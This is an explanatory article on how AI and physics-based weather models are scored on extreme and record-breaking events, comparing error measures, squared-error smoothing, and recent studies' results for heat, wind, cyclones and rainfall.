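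*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of large errors fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. That share is about twice as high in winter as in summer. A similar measure for wind, with a threshold of 4 metres per second, recently fell from a little under 4% to 3%. A model upgrade in November 2024 reduced both the average errors and the share of large ones. It also widened the ensemble so much that individual runs sometimes gave rather extreme scenarios, and ECMWF expected to narrow the ensemble again.

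A large-error rate of 3% is about 11 days a year at each station, so the measure covers fairly large errors, not the rarest ones. It also counts an error of 6 degrees the same as one of 20. Unlike the CRPS, it can reward false certainty. Suppose the temperature will be either 0 or −24°C with equal probability. An honest forecaster gives each a 50% chance and has a CRPS of 6 either way, which counts as a large error. A forecaster who claims to be certain of 0 has a CRPS of 0 half of the time and 24 the other half. This false certainty cuts the share of large errors from 100% to 50% but doubles the average CRPS from 6 to 12. The share of large errors is therefore useful beside an average but could mislead on its own.

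### Why squared error weakens extremes

Many AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to minimise squared error. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains why this makes their forecasts too smooth. A model that predicts a storm of the right strength in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for the storm it missed and once for the storm that did not happen. If the storm raises the wind by 10 units at one location, the two squared errors add up to 200, while a forecast with no storm has a squared error of only 100.

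The same effect can be worked out for a single variable. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and forecasts have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with the outcomes. The mean squared error is

1 + s² − 2ρs,

which is smallest when s = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, forecasts that vary as much as the real weather have a mean squared error of 0.80. Shrinking them all to 60% of their size reduces it to 0.64. But outcomes above 2 happen 2.3% of the time, and the shrunken forecasts predict them only 0.04% of the time, about one-fiftieth as often. The shrunken forecast is a correct estimate of the mean, but someone who reads it as a picture of the coming weather will expect far too few extremes.

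### AI and physics-based models on record weather

This tendency matters most when the weather goes beyond anything in the training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's main single forecast, which solves equations for atmospheric physics. It defines a record as a value beyond anything seen at the same place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

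Across all cases, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi had lower RMSEs than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models did better on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

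Choosing cases by their outcome creates the forecaster's dilemma, so Zhang and colleagues added other checks. HRES was still more accurate than GraphCast when they kept only cases in which both had forecast a record. It also correctly forecast a larger share of records than GraphCast did at the same rate of false alarms.

Zhang also contributed to a later comparison that reached a less one-sided result. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES and three AI models on records in 2022, using the same data as the truth for all four. They report rates of missed records and false alarms, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead. Converting these rates to counts for every 1,000 heat records gives:

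| Model | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 816 | 182 |

HRES misses 263 fewer records than Aurora but raises 878 more false alarms. If all misses are equally harmful and all false alarms are equally harmful, HRES is the better basis for heat warnings when a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Below that ratio, Aurora is better. The ratio may be far higher for a hospital preparing for a heatwave, and lower for a business that has to close whenever it gets a warning.

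Scores differ in how they weight misses and false alarms. Squared error on record cases alone ignores false alarms, and HRES usually ranked first on that measure. Biegert and colleagues also used a score from Taggart that counts only the part of the squared error above a threshold, which they set at each local record. This score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the record on opposite sides. HRES ranked last on it at longer lead times, with false alarms making up 86% of its total for heat.

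Most of the difference between the models came from how often they predicted extremes, not from how well they distinguished dangerous days from safe ones. A user could therefore get more warnings from Aurora by setting the warning threshold slightly below the record.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, had already tested how much information each forecast contains. They converted every single-valued forecast into a probability distribution, based on the weather that had followed similar forecasts from the same model, and scored the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. On 2020 data, GraphCast did better than HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time they examined.

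This score measures how well a forecast could do after correction, and the correction used the same data as the test. The data also had a coarse grid, with points up to about 170 kilometres apart, which may have removed detail that HRES predicts well. In the 2022 comparison, HRES was best by this kind of score at short lead times, and neither type of model was consistently better at longer ones.

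### Models trained to produce distributions

Newer AI models produce an ensemble instead of a single forecast. WeatherNext 2, for example, trains on the CRPS, which rewards a realistic spread of outcomes and so encourages less smoothing of each one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares WeatherNext 2 and another AI ensemble, WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It also includes a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble, because weather services routinely correct raw forecasts. The table gives results for land temperatures in 2022. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

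| Measure | ECMWF | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS over ECMWF, all temperatures | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, heat records | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records above every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The first three rows are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers lead times from 12 hours to five days. ECMWF's raw ensemble underestimated the chance of records. On 19 July 2022, for instance, the temperature in London was higher than every forecast in the ensembles issued 36 hours and 12 hours earlier.

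The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did, but it predicted too many. The last row does not show this because it includes only days when a record was broken.

The results also depend on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues checked forecasts against ECMWF's own estimate of current conditions, made with a recent version of its model. They repeated the analysis with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with an older version. The first dataset had 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 had 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both.

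Measured against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, when most land was in darkness. The AI models scored better at three and a half days, when most land was in daylight. An earlier AI model trained on ERA5 alone showed the reverse pattern to the newer ones. It was the worst in 2020 against ECMWF's own estimate but clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5.

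The AI models did better in a more independent test against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. Both still had difficulty with local extremes, as 50% to 52% of station records exceeded every forecast in their ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's. The comparison covers one variable in one year, and the ECMWF ensemble has since moved to a finer grid.

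For storms, the evidence is mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two already in operational use beat ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. But ECMWF lists overly weak winds around cyclones as a known fault of its own AI model, AIFS. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense class. Zhang and colleagues expect AI ensembles to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because they learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues' results make that less likely for heat, at least for records like those of 2022, but do not show whether AI ensembles would have trouble with rarer events.

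A model can predict the overall pattern of heavy rain well and still miss the peaks. Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026) reports a study by Hong and colleagues of ten very wet days in South Korea in 2020. GraphCast's rainfall maps had a median correlation of about 0.54 with rain-gauge measurements, compared with 0.46 for a physics-based model on a similar grid. Yet on eight of the ten days, GraphCast failed to reproduce observed peaks of more than 100 millimetres in 24 hours.

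Mountains added about 20 millimetres of rain on average, of which GraphCast reproduced 8 and the physics-based model 14. The researchers chose the days because they were wet, so they could not measure how often either model gives false alarms. GraphCast is also an older model with grid points about 25 kilometres apart. The same article describes a 2025 study of the western United States in which an AI model with a 6-kilometre grid represented heavy rain more realistically than a coarser global AI model, but still underestimated some of the largest totals.
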